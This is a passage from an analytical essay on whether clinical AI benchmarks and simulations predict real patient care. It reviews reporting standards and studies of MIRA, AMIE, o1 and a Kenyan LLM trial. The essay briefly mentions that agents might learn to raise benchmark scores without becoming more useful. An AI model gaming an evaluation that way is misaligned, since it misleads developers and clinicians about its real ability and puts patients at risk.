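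The proposal covers what to score but not turn limits, null answers or statistical uncertainty, so two teams could follow it and still publish results that aren't comparable. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues acknowledge that such benchmarks would be expensive to build and that agents might learn to raise their scores without becoming more useful.

In *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model*, Safavi-Naini, Meftah and colleagues (2026) propose eight dimensions as a common way to describe what a test covers. Five describe the clinical situation: the condition, the phase of care, the setting, the task and the role of the health worker. The other three describe whom the AI serves, which step of that person's reasoning it supports and how much authority it has. A developer would state the combinations of these in which a system has proved reliable, much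 as a "model card" describes an AI model's intended uses and limits.

For AgentClinic's published case, the description would include pulmonary embolism, diagnostic work-up and a physician's role. The setting would be harder to fill in because the case file doesn't show whether the man is in an emergency department or a family doctor's office. This omission matters because different tests are available in each.

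The paper's lists contain 1,918 conditions, seven phases, 12 settings, 58 tasks and 86 roles, which make about 800 million clinical combinations. Nobody could test more than a tiny fraction of them. Safavi-Naini and colleagues argue that success in one combination is "minimal evidence" for success in another. This seems too strong, because a model that recognises a clot in the emergency department will probably recognise one on a hospital ward too. Researchers can measure how far such results carry over, and the framework would help them record what they compared, though the team hasn't yet tested it on real systems.

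### What a comparable report needs

Researchers who want to compare models should test them all on the same cases, with the same supporting models and limits. For others to interpret the results or repeat the test, a report also needs to include:

- **Cases:** the release, the number of cases and any that the researchers left out.
- **Doctor agent:** the exact model version, prompt, reasoning setting and tools, and any software that corrects the format of its answers.
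- **Supporting models:** which models play the patient and return test results, and what happens when a result is missing.
- **Limits:** the number of turns, what counts as a turn and the results with at least one other limit.
- **Outcomes:** separate counts of correct, wrong and null answers.
- **Grading:** the rule, the grader's version and prompt, and a check against clinicians.
- **Uncertainty:** 95% intervals, paired comparisons and the number of runs.
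- **Possible leaks:** when the cases became public and when each model's training data ended.

Much of this takes little space to report. For the image cases, one sentence would be enough: "GPT-4.1 diagnosed four of 120 patients correctly and four wrongly, and gave no diagnosis for 112." That would show readers that the main problem was finishing the consultation.

### The case against a single test

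A single mandatory benchmark would make scores easier to compare, but it would also expose every model to the same flaws. If AI Hospital had become the standard, every model would receive a false "no abnormalities" for tests missing from the record. Developers would also have a strong reason to train for the benchmark, and its cases would become less useful as they spread.

Using one prompt for every model also favors some models over others. A prompt that suits Llama 4 may leave MedGemma unable to finish the task. But if each team writes its own prompt, the team that spends the most time on it has an advantage. Researchers can report both a result with a shared prompt, which shows how the models perform with the same instructions, and a result with each developer's preferred setup, which is closer to how people would use them.

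In a 2026 discussion paper quoted by Gumus, the US Food and Drug Administration proposes testing a medical device as deployed "and not the foundation model standing alone". A hospital's product may include its own prompts, tools and safety checks, so a standard test that removes them would measure a different system from the one the hospital uses.

Different uses also need different tests. A system that directs patients to a department has to work from a few vague sentences, while one that advises a specialist may have the full record. Good practice varies between countries too, so a reference answer from a Chinese hospital may not be the best one for a British clinic. A common reporting format would allow for these differences. A small set of shared cases, replaced regularly, could link results from separate benchmarks.

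## Do the scores predict good decisions in real care?

Even if every research team used the same cases, turn limits and grading rules, the scores might still be poor predictors of decisions in real care. A test has predictive validity if its scores predict performance outside the test. For a clinical benchmark, the most direct evidence would be that higher-scoring models make better decisions with real patients. Evidence that good doctors do well on the same test would also help, because a test they fail is probably measuring something other than clinical skill. The most important evidence is whether patients recover better when their doctors use a higher-scoring system.

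None of the four benchmark papers compares its scores with decisions in real care, and none of the clinical studies described below ran any of the four benchmarks, so any evidence linking the two is indirect. Testing whether the benchmarks rank models in the same order as clinical performance does would take many models. If the correlation between benchmark scores and clinical performance were 0.8, researchers would need about 16 models before the 95% interval excluded values below 0.5, but clinical studies usually test one system.

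### Three physicians in AgentClinic

The three physicians who took AgentClinic's test averaged 54%, with a spread of 28.5 points. For example, scores of 25.5%, 54% and 82.5% would produce those figures.

If the three physicians were a random sample, the 95% interval for the average physician's score would extend about 71 points in each direction, which covers the whole scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 62% could therefore be far above or far below that average. Giving the same three people more cases wouldn't narrow the interval much, because the uncertainty comes mostly from the differences between them. Schmidgall and colleagues warn against generalising from so few clinicians.

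### Doctors and agents with the same simulated patients

Two papers published in *Nature* in June 2026 have much better human comparisons. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) tests MIRA, an agent that works inside a simulated electronic health record. MIRA questions a patient agent, orders tests, prescribes drugs, schedules operations and admits patients to hospital. The 574 test cases come from MIMIC-IV and cover eight illnesses, including appendicitis, pneumonia and pulmonary embolism. MIRA's diagnosis matched the hospital's in 88.9% of them.

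Two groups of physicians then worked through 311 of the cases with the same patient agent and the same information.

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct, of 311 | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MIRA | 273 | 87.8 |
| Four board-certified physicians | 243 | 78.1 |
| Four residents and two board-certified physicians | 221 | 71.1 |

MIRA's lead over the board-certified group is too large to be chance. A test of clinical skill should also give more experienced doctors higher scores, but the seven-point difference between the two human groups is only weak evidence that this one does. The difference is about as large as its margin of error, and the groups had only ten doctors in total.

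This simulation avoids some of the faults of the four benchmarks. According to Kather's supplement to *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, the software returns "N/A" for a test the hospital never ran, so MIRA doesn't get a falsely normal result. The researchers also removed a few cases whose records lacked the key evidence, such as a scan from another hospital. They checked all 933 conversations and found none in which the patient agent gave away the diagnosis.

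The physicians may still have been at a disadvantage. The board-certified group requested 28% of the blood values in the original records, compared with MIRA's 51%. In a hospital, doctors get many of those values from a standard panel without requesting each one. The doctors also came from the German system but were working on American cases.

Every patient in the main test had one of the eight illnesses, so MIRA's accuracy doesn't measure how often it would wrongly diagnose one of them in someone with a different illness. MIRA and the physicians scored almost the same on pulmonary embolism, the illness in the running example.

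The safety results are encouraging but come from few patients. In a set of 80 constructed cases of pneumonia and pulmonary embolism, a modified MIRA recommended admission for all 38 patients who needed it, but also for nine of the 42 who could have gone home. No misses in 38 patients is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 9%. In another check, a physician found no dangerous drug interactions among 56 of MIRA's patients, but 15 of its 468 prescriptions gave the wrong route, such as a tablet instead of an injection.

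The other *Nature* paper, *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026), tested simulated care over three visits instead of one. It compared Google's AMIE with 21 primary care physicians on 100 scenarios. In each scenario, AMIE and a physician separately held text-chat visits with a patient actor, who reported new symptoms, test results and responses to treatment along the way. Three specialists then rated each management plan without knowing who had written it. The table gives the percentage of plans rated favourably, with AMIE first and the physicians second.

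| Rating | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall plan appropriate | 95 / 72 | 96 / 80 | 98 / 81 |
| Treatments appropriate | 87 / 66 | 90 / 62 | 94 / 71 |
| Treatments precise enough | 96 / 62 | 95 / 65 | 95 / 67 |

Some of AMIE's advantage probably comes from thoroughness. A plan that names the antibiotic, the dose and the duration will get a better rating than one that says "prescribe an antibiotic", even if the doctor who wrote the shorter plan knows the dose. AMIE had a clear lead on avoiding significant errors at only one of the three visits (98% to 89%). Julie Jacko, a professor of health informatics quoted in The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*, also attributed many of the advantages to "precision and completeness of plans" rather than clinical correctness.

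The scenarios also follow UK guidelines, which AMIE's software searches automatically. The physicians, based in Canada and India, could read the same guidelines but may not have used them in their daily work. But the visits were only a day or two apart, so the physicians had less to remember than they would with a patient who returned after two months.

More recently, Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO outperformed generalist physicians, also in a simulation, while choosing tests with lower estimated costs, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026).

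### Unedited emergency department records

Test designers usually tidy a case before giving it to a model. For *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (*Science*, 2026), Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues instead used the unedited records of 76 emergency patients at a Boston hospital. "We didn't preprocess the data at all," said Adam Rodman, one of the senior researchers, in Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026).

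OpenAI's o1 and two attending physicians each listed up to five possible diagnoses at three points in the patient's stay, using only what was in the record by then. Two other physicians scored the lists and could rarely tell which came from a model. The table shows how often a list included the exact diagnosis or something very close to it.

| Point in the stay | o1 (%) | Physician 1 (%) | Physician 2 (%) |
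|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1 | 55.3 | 50.0 |
| First assessment by an emergency doctor | 72.4 | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6 | 78.9 | 69.7 |

At triage, o1 was right about nine more patients than the better physician, but by admission its lead had shrunk to two. The model was therefore most useful when the least information was available, which is also when a doctor agent in a simulated consultation has the most trouble.

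But o1 read a written record, as models do in ClinicalBench, so it didn't have to obtain any of the information. The two physicians also had only the text, and they were specialists in internal medicine rather than emergency medicine. The scoring was also fairly subjective, since the two raters gave the same score only 54% of the time.

The study is retrospective, so o1's suggestions came too late to affect the patients' care. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues describe the emergency experiment as a proof of concept and call for prospective trials, in which researchers follow patients from the moment the system is used. They also point out that emergency doctors often decide who needs treatment first and who can go home, and that these decisions can matter more than naming the disease.

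### AMIE in a clinic

Google's researchers and a Boston hospital have since tried AMIE with real patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports that 100 adults chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A physician watched every chat and could stop it. The patient's own doctor received the transcript, including AMIE's list of possible diagnoses, before the appointment. The study later appeared in *The Lancet*, according to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*.

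Eight weeks later, three doctors worked out the final diagnosis for each of the 98 patients who had kept their appointments. AMIE had ranked that diagnosis first in 55 cases (56%), among its first three in 73, and somewhere on its list of up to seven in 88 (90%). The abstract gives the 90% figure, but the 56% is closer to what AgentClinic measures, since its doctor agent must name a single disease.

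Other physicians compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the treating doctors, without being told which was which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the appropriateness and safety of the plans. The treating doctors' plans were more practical and cost-effective.

The comparison is hard to interpret because the treating doctors could examine their patients, which AMIE couldn't. They could also read AMIE's suggestions first, so their diagnoses were not independent of it. In 52 of the 98 cases, no diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it rested largely on a doctor's judgement. AMIE may therefore have influenced some of the diagnoses used to score it. Its accuracy was somewhat higher in those 52 cases, although they may have been easier.

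No supervising physician had to stop a chat for safety reasons. Zero stops in 100 chats is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.6%. The preprint reports three occasions when supervisors stepped in to clarify or correct something, while Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that they did so in as many as six chats.

The patients were also at fairly low risk. Clinic staff had already sent emergencies elsewhere, so the woman with the clot in her lung would probably never have reached AMIE. The study excluded patients who were pregnant, had mental health complaints, couldn't use a computer or didn't have English as their main language.

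Two people had to leave the study because they wanted to talk about something other than the complaint in their chart. One had a concern related to pregnancy and the other a mental health concern. A simulated patient can't surprise a doctor agent in this way if its opening complaint and diagnosis come from the same record.

### A trial that counted treatment failures

The clinic study had no control group, so it can't show whether AMIE made anyone healthier. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial that addresses this question for a different kind of system. It ran between April and July 2025 at 16 clinics in Kenya, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide much of the care. The researchers randomly assigned 103 officers to use the clinics' electronic records with or without an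 LLM that commented on their notes and warned of possible mistakes.

Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the LLM group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the LLM, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. In absolute terms, the plausible effect ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. A large benefit is unlikely, but a small one remains possible. Detecting a modest effect on rarer events such as deaths and hospital admissions would have required more than 100,000 patients.

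Ratings of the officers' work did improve. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds that an officer had recorded an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the LLM, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. On a benchmark that scored diagnoses and plans, this would have been a clear success. But most of these patients would have recovered anyway, so better decisions could have prevented only a few failures. The reviewers were also judging what the officers wrote, so the LLM may have improved the notes more than the care.

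Unlike a doctor agent in a benchmark, which carries out its own decisions, an assistant depends on someone taking its advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the LLM's most serious warnings and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of these visits and partly in another 57%.

Following more of the advice wouldn't always have been better. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* covers 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics in 2024. Physicians found actively harmful advice in 115 of them, and 67 of those recommendations ended up in the final notes. In 118 other visits, the clinician's first notes contained a risk that the revised notes removed completely. The value of such a system depends on whether clinicians can tell its good advice from its bad, and none of the four benchmarks tests this.

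Similar problems appear under more controlled conditions. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% on six diagnostic cases that Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues reused from an earlier experiment. Physicians who could consult GPT-4 scored 76%, and physicians without it scored 74%. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes in its background a later randomized trial with a modest improvement, so how a model fits into a doctor's work may matter.

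### Are the benchmark scores too low or too high?

The published scores probably understate what current models can do. Most come from models of 2023 to 2025, and some reflect largely null answers. The software around a model can also matter a great deal, as MIRA shows. According to The Decoder, MIRA runs on GPT-4o and o1-preview, both already outdated when the paper appeared. GPT-4o by itself diagnosed only 24% of AgentClinic's MIMIC-IV cases, while MIRA diagnosed 89% of its own cases from the same database. MIRA's eight illnesses are probably easier to recognise, and o1-preview is the stronger of its two models, but I doubt those differences account for the whole 65-point gap.

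Newer models may also need less help from such software. AMIE's setup brought little or no improvement over the plain model in automatically graded simulations when Liévin and colleagues moved it from Gemini 1.5 Flash to the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. A low score is hard to interpret without a human score to compare it with. In AI Hospital, o1 scored 45 out of 100, but nobody knows what a physician would score there. Even MIRA's board-certified physicians missed more than a fifth of their cases.

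Studies with real people provide most of the evidence that simulations make care look too easy. Bean and colleagues found that real users did much worse than simulated ones with the same models. AMIE's results also suggest this. When actors played the patients, specialists rated 95% of AMIE's first-visit plans appropriate, compared with 72% of the physicians' plans. In the clinic, AMIE no longer had that advantage, and the doctors did better on cost and practicality. The change can't all be due to the patients, because the clinic study used a different version of AMIE, different raters, and doctors who could examine the patient and read AMIE's notes.

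Both readings can be right. MIRA and the emergency department study suggest that models can diagnose well once they have the facts, so a low score from 2024 is poor evidence that a current model lacks medical knowledge. The clinic study and the Kenyan trial concern what happens when patients choose what to mention and clinicians choose what to accept. A model could therefore score 95% in AgentClinic and still make no measurable difference to patients' health.

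Researchers could test the link more directly, without a large trial, by building simulated patients from the records of people who had already talked to a system such as AMIE and having the same version of the system diagnose them. If it correctly diagnosed a simulated patient after missing the diagnosis in the real one, researchers could compare the two transcripts to see what the simulation had made easier.
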